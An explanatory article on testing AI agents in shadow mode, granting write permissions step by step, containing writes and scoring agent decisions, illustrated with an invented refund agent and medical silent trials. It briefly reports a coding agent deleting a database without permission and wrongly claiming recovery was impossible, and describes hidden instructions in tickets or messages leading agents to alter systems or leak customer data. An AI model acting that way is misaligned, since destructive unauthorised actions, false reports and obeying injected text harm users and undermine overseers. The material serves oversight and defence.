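# Shadow-mode deployment and staged write permissions for autonomous agents

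## What shadow mode, write permission and a backup agent are

Shadow-mode deployment tests an AI agent on live work without letting it affect anything. The agent receives the same inputs as the people or software doing the job, and a log records every decision it would have made. If a review finds those decisions sound, the organisation can introduce staged write permissions, which let the agent carry out one kind of action while the organisation monitors the results before considering the next. The organisation may also keep a second agent, built on a different model, to take over when the first one fails.

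An agent is a language model with tools that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The model alone only produces text. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that separate software, the harness, connects the model to files, accounts and other programs and determines what it can do. The dependable controls are in the harness. For example, a model may not follow an instruction to make no payments, but it cannot pay anyone if the harness has no payment credentials.

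Write permission means credentials that let an agent change something outside itself, such as a record, a payment or a setting. An organisation can grant these credentials without altering the agent, which makes the step easy to underrate. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky gives the example of a broadband provider's support agent that is allowed to check outages and prepare repair tickets, and later receives credentials to change a network configuration or update a customer's account. Once the agent has those credentials, a malicious instruction hidden in a ticket could affect the network, whereas before it could only have spoiled a draft.

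How much a bad write matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. The agent told him that recovery was impossible, but saved checkpoints made it possible, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to reverse.

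An approval rule determines whether an agent must get a person's consent before taking an action it is permitted to take. The paper *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help to run scientific workflows. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project directories without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, partly because an unprompted write to an agent's own configuration could change its permissions. Submitting a workflow always requires the user's approval. Other systems group such settings into modes. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness for tool-using agents with four modes: reading only, planning without side effects, making changes within a project, and full access, where checks on high-risk actions still apply.

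### An invented example: refunds at a retailer

A hypothetical retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a week. Its staff have decided all of them so far, and it wants an agent to take over. The agent has four tools, which let it read orders, add notes, pay refunds of up to $500 and close accounts. Only reading orders leaves the retailer's records unchanged. A clerk can quickly delete a mistaken note, but the retailer may never recover a refund sent to the wrong person, and an honest customer whose account the agent closes may leave before anyone reopens it. If the agent paid one $500 refund per request, it would pay out $1 million in a week. An agent working properly would not come near that total, but the limit on each refund doesn't prevent it.

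The invented retailer's staff are the incumbent, meaning the people or system that make the live decisions while the new agent is tested. The retailer starts the agent in shadow mode, where it runs on live inputs and its decisions are recorded but never take effect. Suppose a customer wants $80 back for a lamp that arrived broken. The request goes to a member of staff as usual, and a copy goes to the agent. The agent reads the order, decides to refund the $80 and calls the payment tool. The harness logs the call but sends no money. The customer sees only the staff member's decision. After a week, the retailer has up to 2,000 pairs of staff and agent decisions to compare.

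"Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) is about finding such agents on company computers. In shadow mode, by contrast, the employer has installed the agent on purpose and keeps the log.

### From parallel payrolls to shadow agents

Businesses tested new systems beside old ones long before language models existed. In parallel running, a business that is changing computer systems, or replacing clerks with a computer, feeds the same inputs to both the old and new systems for an agreed period. The business uses the old system's results, and staff compare the two sets before they switch the old system off. This is expensive because the business pays for the same work twice, but the old system is still available if the new one turns out to be wrong.

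LEO I, an early business computer that the London catering firm J. Lyons & Co. built for its own offices, illustrates the caution but not the side-by-side comparison. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) dates a successful trial of the payroll program to 1 January 1953. LEO calculated an employee's pay in 1.5 seconds, a job that had taken an experienced clerk eight minutes. The regular payroll had to be on time because most of the staff were paid weekly, and Lyons did not consider the computer reliable enough for it until December. One successful trial had shown that the program could calculate pay, but not that the machine would be working every week when wages were due.

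Web companies later used hidden runs mainly to find out whether their servers could handle the load. Facebook expected its chat feature to go from no users to 70 million almost overnight. For a period before the launch, ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, checked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, while showing nothing on the screen (Facebook, 2008). The company called this a dark launch. *Dark Launching* (2020), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, defines a dark launch as one in which users cannot tell that their visits are calling the new code. The entry adds that a dark launch can double as parallel running, in which the site calls both the old and new code, compares the results and returns only one.

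A hidden test can't measure outcomes that depend on a choice by the user, so *Dark Launching* recommends a canary release for those cases. *Canary Release*, on the same site, describes this as routing some users to the new version, adding more as confidence grows, and sending them back to the old one if problems appear. In a canary release for an agent, the agent acts on a small share of live cases while the incumbent handles the rest. People sometimes say "dark launch" when they mean a canary, and the confusion matters because the new system's decisions affect the customers in a canary.

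Shadow mode in driving software again centred on comparing decisions. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry self-driving technology and run it in "shadow" mode. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the aim was to learn when the software might have avoided or caused an accident had it been in control. Tesla later explained in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, that features ran in the background without operating the car's controls. Tesla compared them with its existing driver-assistance system and with what human drivers did. The company claimed to draw on billions of miles of driving from customers' cars. In the same reporting year it tested no car in autonomous mode on California's public roads.

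A shadow run can gather an enormous amount of data cheaply because the human keeps driving, but for the same reason the data never includes the results of the software's own steering. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, everything the cameras record from then on follows from the driver's decision.

Writers on language-model agents have adopted the method with little change. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends first replaying recorded tasks in a sandbox, then copying live requests to the agent while suppressing side effects, and promoting the agent only when its measured behaviour is stable. This is sensible release-engineering advice, but the problem with the car is worse when testing an agent.

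### Why an agent is harder to shadow than a classifier

A classifier takes one input and returns one label. If the invented retailer only wanted software to mark each request "pay" or "decline", a shadow run would simply store each label and compare it with the staff's decision. Withholding the label would not affect the test, because the classifier does not use the result of its decision.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which an agent perceives its surroundings, plans, acts, reflects on the outcome and learns from it. A minor error early in this loop can lead to a serious action later, and the more steps a task takes, the more likely an error becomes. Suppose the refund agent takes six steps per request and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes about 94% of requests without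 an error (0.99 to the sixth power), which leaves roughly 117 of the 2,000 weekly requests with at least one. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may notice and repair its own mistakes, so the figure is only a guide.

The agent's actions also change what it sees next. In live work, the refund agent might pay the $80, reread the order to check that it shows the refund, and add a note about it. In shadow mode, the harness blocks the payment, so the agent gets no real receipt. If the harness returns an error instead, the agent may try again or pass the case to staff, neither of which it would have done live. If the harness falsely reports success, the agent may reread the order, find no refund and try to pay again. If the harness ends the run at the first write, the log contains nothing about the later steps. What the agent does after a blocked action is therefore weaker evidence of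 what it would do live.

A preview shows the exact write an agent proposes without carrying it out, so that a person can judge the decision. A shadow target is a disposable copy of the live system that receives the agent's writes, so the agent can continue to its next steps. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated workflows in code repositories, includes both in a series of stages, from reports only to direct writes to the live system. It calls a preview "staged" and work on a shadow target "shadow evaluation". Neither method shows how the customer would have responded to the agent, because the person with the broken lamp replies to the member of staff instead.

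### The order of work

The invented retailer must first build a shadow run that gives the agent real requests but blocks all its writes. Someone then has to score the log. Counting how often the agent agrees with the staff is a start, but the staff also make mistakes, so the agent may be right when they disagree.

The retailer then has to decide which actions, if any, the evidence is sufficient to allow. A week of 2,000 requests might include plenty of small refunds and hardly any account closures. A good overall score would then be weak evidence about closures, the action in this example likely to hurt a customer most. This is the main reason to grant permission by kind of action rather than all at once. The retailer might first let the agent add notes, then let it pay small refunds in a canary with a person approving each one, and leave account closures to the staff for a long time or permanently.

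The retailer monitors the agent after granting it write permission, because the shadow log describes last month's customers and last month's version of the model. If the results get worse, the retailer needs to be able to revoke one permission without shutting down everything else, and it needs somewhere to send the requests in the meantime.

### What a backup is for

Live work from a failed agent can go to a backup agent, a second agent built on a different model and ready to take over. This handover is called failover, and how much it helps depends on what has failed.

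Lost service is the easier case because the harness can detect it without any information about refunds. If the company that hosts the refund agent's model has an outage, requests to the model time out, and the harness redirects the work to a model hosted by another company. Switching models doesn't help if both agents depend on the thing that failed, such as the retailer's own payment system or an expired login. Engineers use the term "common cause" for one fault or dependency that disables several components at once.

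Wrong decisions are harder for a backup agent to handle. If the main agent misreads the returns policy and starts refunding goods that customers sent back too late, every tool call succeeds and no alarm sounds. Failover does not begin until a person or a monitoring check notices the pattern, and by then the refunds have been paid. The backup may also misread the same sentence of the policy, which would be a coincident failure (two models or programs failing on the same case). A second model therefore protects well against losing one provider, but its protection against bad judgment is smaller and less certain, and depends on how often the two models go wrong together.

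## Setting up a shadow run that cannot change the live system

Most of the work in building the invented retailer's shadow run is outside the model. The retailer must copy the refund requests, create an account for the agent, intercept its writes and record its decisions.

### Copying the requests and creating an account

A small program sends the agent a copy of each request as it arrives. GitHub's *CorrectionOps*, a guide to comparing an agent's predictions with people's later decisions, calls this program a relay. The relay forwards only stable facts, such as an item's identifier, the type of event and the time, and does not assess whether a decision was right. The retailer's relay should run alongside the staff's queue, not in front of it, so that a fault in the shadow run never delays a customer.

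The copy has to capture the order as it stood when the request arrived. Suppose a clerk refunds the $80 lamp at 10:05, but the agent doesn't open the order until 10:20. It sees the refund and decides to pay nothing. The log then records a disagreement, although the agent might have agreed with the clerk if it had seen the order before the refund. The retailer can prevent this by saving the order's state when the request arrives and having the agent read that version.

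The agent also needs its own account in every system it reads, so that the retailer can grant it read access only and identify its activity in each system's logs. Borrowing an existing login is quicker. Ghalwash and Staples (2026), in *Is It Safe to Give an AI Agent Access to Your Production Database?*, write that this usually happens when someone meets a login prompt, uses whatever administrator password is available and never narrows the access.

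### Catching the writes and recording the decisions

The agent should have the same tools in the shadow run as in the live system, because it might decide differently without them. For example, the harness offers a payment tool with the usual name and arguments, but connects it to a recorder instead of the payment system.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened to public preview in June, runs agents on code repositories and separates their decisions from writes even in live use. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent reads the repository through one tool server and sends its proposed changes to another, which only stores them. After the agent exits, other software discards operations that the workflow doesn't allow, caps their number and removes unwanted content. The remaining changes take effect only after these steps. A shadow run can use the same design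 without applying the changes.

The software that makes the changes needs write credentials, and the agent must have no way to reach them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires a separate job to hold those credentials and to receive the agent's proposals as a stored file. An attacker who took over the agent would then gain only read access. A script checks the workflow files for any agent job with write permission. If the retailer follows this design, the process that runs its agent will have no payment key, so a bug in the recorder could lose a log entry but could not trigger an $80 payment.

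The harness should store each decision as the agent makes it. GitHub advises against reconstructing predictions from logs. The record in *CorrectionOps* contains the item's identifier, the predicted action, the version of the instructions and the time. The refund agent's record also needs the exact model version, the versions of its tools and returns policy, and the data it read. If someone edits the prompt on Wednesday, the week's 2,000 decisions come from two versions of the agent, and nobody can separate them without version numbers.

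Staff should not see the agent's decision before making their own, and the agent should not be able to edit the record. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a log that makes later edits detectable. For each record R, the system computes a fingerprint h from the record and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = SHA256(h(i−1) ‖ R(i))

SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code, and the double bar joins two texts end to end. If someone altered Tuesday's first refund, its fingerprint and every later one would no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the retailer has to keep the latest one outside the log.

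### Four ways to handle a blocked write

When the refund agent calls the payment tool to refund the $80 lamp, the harness can handle the call in four ways.

The simplest harness records the agent's first write call and ends the run. If that call is the refund, the retailer gets the order number, the amount and the card, and everything the agent read before deciding was real. This method loses any later steps, and it can miss the refund itself. If the agent adds a note before issuing the refund, the harness records the note and stops.

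The harness can **return an invented success** by replying that the payment went through and making up a receipt number. GitHub's specification similarly provides temporary identifiers, which let an agent refer to an issue (an entry in a project's task list) before it exists. The refund agent can then add a note with the receipt number, but the order still shows no refund. If the agent pays again, a reviewer can't tell whether it would have done so in live work. The harness also accepts payments that the real system would refuse, perhaps because the card has expired, so the retailer never sees how the agent handles a refusal.

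The harness can **simulate the new state** by keeping a list of the changes the agent tried to make and applying them to everything the agent reads next. The order then shows an $80 refund, and the agent can finish the case. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator with separate components for checking a tool call, writing the reply and tracking the state of the task. A language model could do all of this without anyone having to program each tool, but it may get the new state wrong.

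*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as simulators. Each model received a system's state, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Even when the state was wrong, the reply was often correct. On calls that made three or more changes, four of the models matched the reply exactly in 50–64% of their failures. In such a case, a refund agent using the simulator would receive a convincing confirmation and then read an incorrect order record.

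The test counted a single wrong field as a failure, even a timestamp that the model had no way to know, and the main results come from models running without extended reasoning. A simulator that only had to get the refund amount and status right might do better. But the retailer's agent has just four tools, and ordinary code is a safer way to simulate them. *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses code to simulate its tools. When started from the same recorded states as the real tools, the simulated tools gave replies much closer to the real ones than a baseline simulator did. The baseline gave generic error messages where the real server had specific codes. The retailer could check its own simulator by replaying past staff refunds and comparing the resulting orders.

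**The agent can write to a shadow target**, a disposable copy of the order system. It pays the refund there, and the retailer's real software works out what changes. This can expose faults that a reviewer wouldn't notice in the decision itself. In *AgileLog*, Bhat, Hong and colleagues (2026) had an agent add restocking orders to a stream of events, and they deliberately put a formatting error in one of them. When the agent wrote directly to the live stream, the bad event crashed the program that processed it. The live program kept running when the agent instead wrote to a private copy, where a duplicate of the program tried the event first.

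An ordinary copy goes out of date as soon as the live system changes. Bhat and colleagues built copies that keep receiving live data while the agent's writes stay private, which suits an agent that monitors events. In the lamp case, such a copy would also receive the clerk's $80 refund, and the agent's own payment might be refused as a duplicate. Comparing the agent fairly with the staff requires a separate copy for each request, frozen when the request arrives. If the invented retailer's database held 50 gigabytes, full copies for 2,000 requests a week would take 100 terabytes. *BranchBench* (2026) explains that full copies become impractical because they duplicate data they could share. Copy-on-write avoids this duplication by storing only the parts that change.

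Payments and emails are harder to contain because they take effect outside the database. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that tries out an agent's possible next steps in private copies. It keeps file changes inside each copy but has to block network messages because it can't delay them. If the retailer copied its refund software and left the connections in place, the copy could pay the real customer $80 and email her about it. The copy therefore needs stand-ins for the payment company and the email service, so even a shadow target includes some simulation.

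### GitHub's rollout ladder

GitHub's rollout starts with reports only, then moves to previews, a shadow target if necessary, and finally live writes. Previews are usually enough when the main risk is a bad decision. A shadow target is for testing the writes themselves, for instance whether permissions work or whether simultaneous runs create duplicates. The retailer could judge from previews whether the agent is right to refund the lamp, but it would need a shadow target to find out whether two requests about the same lamp lead to two refunds.

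GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains how to preview one type of output while leaving others live. During a preview, GitHub's built-in outputs skip their writes automatically, but a custom job has to check a setting and skip the write itself. GitHub gives the example of a job that posts to the chat service Slack. If its programmer forgot the check, the job would post the message even during a preview.

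GitHub's guide also defines what counts as the truth when someone later compares the agent's predictions with events. The live system and trusted human actions remain authoritative, whatever happens on the shadow target. A later correction counts only if its origin is clear, and the guide calls for a record of who or what made it, whether it was manual or automatic, whether the source is trusted and where the correction came from.

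Suppose a clerk declines the lamp refund, and that night a program pays it because the courier has reported damage. The payment is real, but no clerk has reconsidered the request. The sample code in *CorrectionOps* tells people from programs by account name, treating accounts with GitHub's bot suffix as bots and all others as human. An automated account with an ordinary name would count as human, so the retailer would do better to keep a list of its automated accounts.

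GitHub also wants the shadow target to stay small and disposable so it doesn't become a second system that people rely on. *CorrectionOps* adds that a team should define the evidence or approvals required for live writes before building the rollout.

### Why the limit belongs in the database

A tool wrapper (code that filters the agent's calls) is more dependable than an instruction in the prompt, but it covers only the calls that go through it. Aerospike, a database company, calls the profiles that restrict an agent's tools in its Voyager program "a convenience guardrail, not a security boundary". Voyager filters by tool name alone, and Aerospike advises restricting the database account when an agent must stay within a set level of access. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* likewise treats the read-only switch in its tool server as an extra defence and the database's own permissions as authoritative.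 Both companies sell databases, but their argument doesn't rest on trusting them, because a database that refuses writes from an account will refuse them whichever program sends them.

Tiger Data, the database company for which Ghalwash and Staples write, offers both kinds of control. Its read-only mode removes the tools for creating, resizing and deleting databases from the agent's list. The server also rejects writes in any session the agent opens through Tiger Data's tools. The agent could still connect some other way with a more powerful account, so Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* recommends a separate database role with read-only rights, which applies however the agent connects. A new read-only role can't read any table until an administrator grants access, so the retailer could let the agent read orders and returns but not staff salaries.

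The role also guards against a mistake in the settings. Read-only mode can protect every database, only those tagged as production, or none. Tiger Data's *Tiger CLI reference* shows the mode switched off in its sample settings, and new databases are tagged as development by default. A retailer that protected only databases tagged as production could leave its live orders open to writes if that database still had the development tag.

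Server-side limits can take more work to set up, which helps explain why people settle for weaker ones. MotherDuck's *Restricting to read-only access* compares three ways to keep an assistant from writing to its data service. Blocking the write tool in the client takes one click. The server-side option is a special access token that needs manual configuration and replaces the normal login. The retailer faces the same choice with its payment company and should ask for a key that can look up payments but not make them.

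### How reading can do harm

An agent can slow down a live system just by reading from it. Bhat and colleagues asked an agent to look for anomalies in a million sensor records while another program followed new readings from the same stream. They recorded the agent's run and replayed it on Kafka, a widely used data-streaming system. The other program's average delay was 14 times as long when the agent was querying as when it was thinking, and its 99th-percentile delay was 130 times as long.

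That was a single recorded run with very large reads. The retailer's 2,000 requests a week come to about 12 an hour, and looking up one order for each would add little load. Searching the whole order history each time could add a noticeable amount. A read-only role stops the agent from changing data but doesn't limit the load it creates. Tiger Data recommends a read replica, a separate copy for reading, to keep that load off the main database.

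The retailer pays for the agent's model on top of its own staff, even when the agent only reads. Some tools also incur charges without changing business records. For example, creating, copying or resizing a Tiger Data database can incur charges, so the setting that protects all databases also disables the agent's tools for those actions.

Refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes photographs of people's homes. A shadow run may send these to the company that hosts the model, and it stores another copy in the log, although staff could have decided the requests without either. The retailer can reduce this exposure by having the database return only an answer, such as whether a customer has had more than three refunds this year, instead of the underlying records, as Ghalwash and Staples recommend. Database permissions don't prevent another risk they point out, which is that hidden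 instructions in a text can lead an agent to reveal data it is allowed to read.

An agent can leak data just by opening a web page, because the page's address can contain information. A customer's message might hide an instruction to open a page whose address includes another customer's email. The site's owner would then find that email in the site's logs, although the agent had changed nothing. GitHub runs its agents behind a firewall that restricts where they can connect, and keeps passwords and access keys in separate containers. The refund agent needs customer data to do its job, so the firewall matters more for the retailer. A firewall that allows only a short list of addresses would block the malicious page.

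Some commands that look like reads also change things. Aerospike's *MCP access profiles* leaves a general information command out of the read-only profile because it can also change settings or empty a set of data. Ordinary business software can have the same problem. If the retailer's order system marks a request "in progress" when anyone opens it, the agent could open the lamp request first, and a clerk might then skip it, leaving the customer waiting for a refund that nobody was handling. The agent should read such records from a copy.

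### Checking for leaks

Before the first real request, a tester should log in with the agent's credentials, bypass the harness and try each forbidden action: making a payment, adding a note, closing an account and opening a website that isn't on the permitted list. The payment company, the order system or the firewall should refuse each one. The tester bypasses the harness because it could block an action before it reached those systems. The tester should use invented orders so that an attempt that succeeds doesn't harm a real customer.

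Similar test records can stay in place during the shadow run. The retailer creates orders for invented customers, with email addresses and cards that it controls, and sends refund requests about them to the agent but not to the staff. Nobody else has a reason to touch these orders, so a changed record, a payment or an email probably means a leak. Each order can also contain a unique phrase. If that phrase appears in the firewall's record of traffic to an unexpected address, the agent has sent customer data out. A plain search would miss an encoded phrase, so finding nothing doesn't prove that no data got out. The retailer excludes these requests when it compares the agent's performance with the staff's.

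The retailer should then check the live systems' own logs, because a harness that fails to stop a write may also fail to record it. These logs should show no successful writes under the agent's account. This check won't find writes made through another account, such as an email that the refund software sent on the agent's behalf. To catch those, the retailer traces each refund and customer email from that week back to the employee or established process behind it. The retailer can also compare GitHub's separate logs for the firewall, the model and the tools. A connection in the firewall log that matches no model request or tool call suggests that the agent has a route out that the harness doesn't control. The retailer should repeat these checks after every change to the agent's tools or permissions.

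## Scoring the shadow record, and what it cannot show

The quickest way to score the invented retailer's pairs of decisions is by agreement, the share of pairs in which the agent and the staff made the same decision. Software can calculate it without anyone reading a request, but it measures only how closely the agent's decisions match the staff's.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose every request has one right answer, pay or decline, and the staff and the agent each choose it 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the agent is no more likely to fail on a request that a clerk got wrong. Both are then right on 90.25% of requests (0.95 × 0.95) and both wrong on 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 90.5% of requests. In a week of 2,000 requests, they disagree on 190, and the agent is right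 in about half of those. They agree on the other 1,810, but both are wrong in about five of them.

Suppose another agent copies the staff, perhaps because it can read their notes on the order. It scores 100% for agreement on the 2,000 requests, but it makes the same 100 mistakes as the staff and is no more accurate than the first agent. An agent that was right 99% of the time, again with independent errors, would agree with the staff on only 94.1% of requests, so ranking the agents by agreement would put the copier above it.

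An agent can also copy staff without seeing their decisions on current cases. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past visits to predict which diagnoses and orders, such as tests and referrals, clinicians would record. They warn that such a model can reproduce clinicians' biases, including a habit of overlooking some conditions. The retailer would run a similar risk if it put examples of past refund decisions in the agent's instructions.

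Even when the retailer knows how accurate its staff are, the agreement rate doesn't determine how accurate the agent is. With the same 90.5% agreement and staff who are right 95% of the time, but without the assumption of independence, the agent could make anywhere from 90 to 290 errors a week. It would make 290 if the staff were right in every disagreement, and 90 if all 100 of the staff's errors fell among the disagreements. Someone has to read the cases to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

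### Deciding who was right

An adjudicator is a third person who decides which answer was correct. If adjudicators know which answer came from the agent, their opinion of AI could affect the verdict, so it's better to hide the source.

Streiffer and colleagues had ten clinicians review 799 visits. For each visit, a clinician saw one list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from the treating clinician or from one of two versions of the model. The reviewer marked every item they disagreed with and added any that seemed missing. The researchers had decided in advance to call the model equivalent to the clinicians if the average number of objections differed by less than one per visit. The main version met this standard for diagnoses, with a difference of about 0.3, but not for orders, with a difference of 1.3. The reviewers also objected to the treating clinicians' diagnoses,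 a median of one time per visit. A score based on agreement with the treating clinicians would have counted those diagnoses as correct.

Seeing a suggested answer can influence an adjudicator even when its source is hidden. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 17 research staff grade side effects described in cancer patients' notes, sometimes by hand and sometimes starting from an AI system's answers. When they worked by hand, the staff agreed only modestly about current severity, scoring 0.22 and 0.51 on two sets of notes, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they started from the AI's answers, they scored 0.85 and 0.82. Yet the share of severity grades that matched the experts' rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the staff anchored on the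 AI's answers, which can increase agreement without making people much more accurate.

The retailer's adjudicator should therefore decide each request from the order, the customer's message and the returns policy before seeing either decision. The retailer can then reveal both decisions in random order, without the agent's written explanation, because its style might show which decision was the agent's. The adjudicator should also be able to call both decisions acceptable. Streiffer and colleagues point out that clinicians often choose between equivalent laboratory tests, which can make two sound decisions look like a disagreement. If the returns policy allows either a refund or a replacement, the agent should not score lower for choosing the one the clerk didn't.

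A second adjudicator should decide some of the same cases, because one person's verdicts may reflect personal habits. In another part of Gallifant and colleagues' project, an oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes. They agreed closely, and the assistant labelled the rest alone.

The five shared errors don't appear among the disagreements, so only a random check of the agreements can find them. If the errors are independent, a check of 100 agreements will find 0.28 errors on average, and usually none. If the agent copies the staff, the same check will find about five. A small check is therefore a reasonable way to detect widespread copying but a poor way to count rare shared errors. The retailer should mix the sampled agreements with the disagreements so that adjudicators can't tell which kind they are reading.

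Sometimes the eventual outcome is a better basis for scoring a case than an adjudicator's judgment. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted, on admission, how long a child would stay. Over six months, the hospital stored the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions and kept them hidden from clinicians. The researchers later compared the predictions with the actual stays.

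The retailer can do the same when a returned lamp reaches the warehouse and someone checks whether it is broken. A disputed card payment may take months to appear. If the retailer scored every request on the same day, the latest week would look best because its complaints had not yet arrived. It should wait the same time after each request, say 60 days, and treat the adjudicator's verdict as provisional until then.

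### Which errors matter

An overall score can hide a kind of case the agent handles badly. Suppose the week's requests call for 1,980 refund decisions and 20 decisions about closing an account. An agent that was right on 96% of the refunds and only half of the closures would still score 95.5% overall. The retailer needs a separate score for each action it might later allow, and for groups within it, such as large refunds or messages in Spanish.

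Streiffer and colleagues report two averages that show how large the gap can be. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. The model scored 0.904 when common diagnoses counted for more and 0.384 when all 669 diagnoses counted equally. The researchers gave a zero to any diagnosis for which they couldn't calculate F1, which lowers the second average. Even so, the first average gives little information about how well the model identifies uncommon conditions.

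*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats checks across groups of patients as a core requirement of a shadow run. It also requires stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the AI can influence care. For a refund agent, a difficult input might be a message that mixes three orders or a photograph too dark to show the damage. Real requests may include few such cases, so the retailer would have to create some.

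Some errors also do more damage than others. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a system that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that its patient-management guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of them. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Measuring only guideline compliance would have made the system look almost faultless.

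The simplest correction is to give each kind of error a cost and multiply it by the number of errors. Suppose asking a customer for an unnecessary photo costs the retailer $2, and wrongly closing an account costs $300. An agent that makes 100 unnecessary photo requests in a week costs the retailer $200, while one whose only errors are five wrongful closures costs $1,500. The costs are judgments, so the retailer should publish the counts beside the total and check whether its choice of agent changes when it doubles or halves a cost.

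*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for running online services, recommends penalizing an attempted unsupported write more heavily than an unnecessary read. In a shadow run, the attempt should count even though the harness blocked it, because a refund agent that tries to close an account without opening the customer's history would have closed it live.

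They also recommend rewarding an agent that abstains when the decisive evidence is missing. If a customer's message doesn't say which of two lamps broke, passing the request to staff is a correct decision. Counting every handover as a failure would favour an agent that guesses, while ignoring handovers would favour one that attempts only easy cases. If handovers were ignored, an agent that decided 500 of the 2,000 requests and got 495 right would score 99% for accuracy, despite leaving 1,500 to staff. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report both the cases an agent attempted and those it could have attempted.

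The costs can also show when the agent should hand a request over. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a clerk's review. If the clerk would get the case right, the agent should escalate when

p × L > c

If a review costs $4, the agent should escalate an $80 refund when its chance of error exceeds 5%. For an account closure that would lose $300 if wrong, the threshold is about 1.3%. These thresholds are useful only if the agent estimates its chance of error realistically, which the shadow record can test. When the agent reports a 5% chance of error, adjudicators should find it wrong in about one in 20 cases.

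### Right answers without the right evidence

An agent can also reach the right final decision by luck. OpenRCA 2.0 tests for this in root-cause analysis, where an agent searches a failing system's records for what went wrong. It contains 500 failures, with labels for each step from cause to symptom. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent named the right service in 76.0% of cases but gave a verified causal path in only 61.5%. It found the complete set of root causes in 20.7%.

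The two lower figures reflect different problems. An answer without a verified path may be a guess, and the agent may guess wrongly next time. An answer that misses some causes may be well supported but lead to an incomplete repair. The percentages don't transfer to other systems, because the failures were injected on purpose and real ones may have less tidy causes. The gap between the percentages is still a good reason to score more than the answer.

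Coding agents have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites AgentLens, a study of software-repair agents, which found that between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed the tests, depending on the model, did so after a chaotic or unverified process. Ranking the models by process quality gave a different order from ranking them by tests passed.

Examining an agent's steps is useful in practice because they show what to repair. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studied 5,000 diagnosis attempts by ten combinations of agent software and model. In successful attempts, the agents tended to stay with the parts of the system affected by the fault and to use the evidence they retrieved. In failed ones, they more often looked elsewhere or left decisive evidence unused. A prototype tool built from these findings improved accuracy in each of the 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage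 points.

Suppose the agent approves the $80 lamp refund because the customer has spent a lot with the retailer, while the policy allows it because the lamp arrived broken. The decision is right, but the same agent might refund a loyal customer who broke a lamp at home and refuse a new customer whose lamp broke in the post. The adjudicator can check whether the agent opened the delivery record and the relevant part of the policy, and whether the decision followed from them. The log of tool calls is better evidence for this than the agent's explanation, because a model can write a plausible explanation for a decision it reached some other way.

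Checking an agent's steps takes longer than checking its answer, so the retailer could check the steps for every account closure and large refund, and for a random sample of the rest.

### Silent trials in medicine

Medicine has the best-documented shadow runs. In a silent trial, an AI system processes current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them can't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for it. They describe a major gap in the evidence on how AI performs where it will be used.

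*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why a hospital might want that evidence. The model in the study used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for an obstruction. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on held-out original data. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded its predictions for 523 kidneys without telling the clinical team, and the score fell to 0.50.

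The model had classified every kidney as obstructed, so a score that counted only missed obstructions would have been perfect.

The researchers first suspected that the children's ages or the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, which gave the model different input even after the same processing. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. Because the team had found this fix using the same 523 kidneys, it retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 others, where the model scored 0.91.

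No clinician had acted on the faulty predictions. But the model's score depended partly on doctors' judgment, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and doctors decide which children have surgery.

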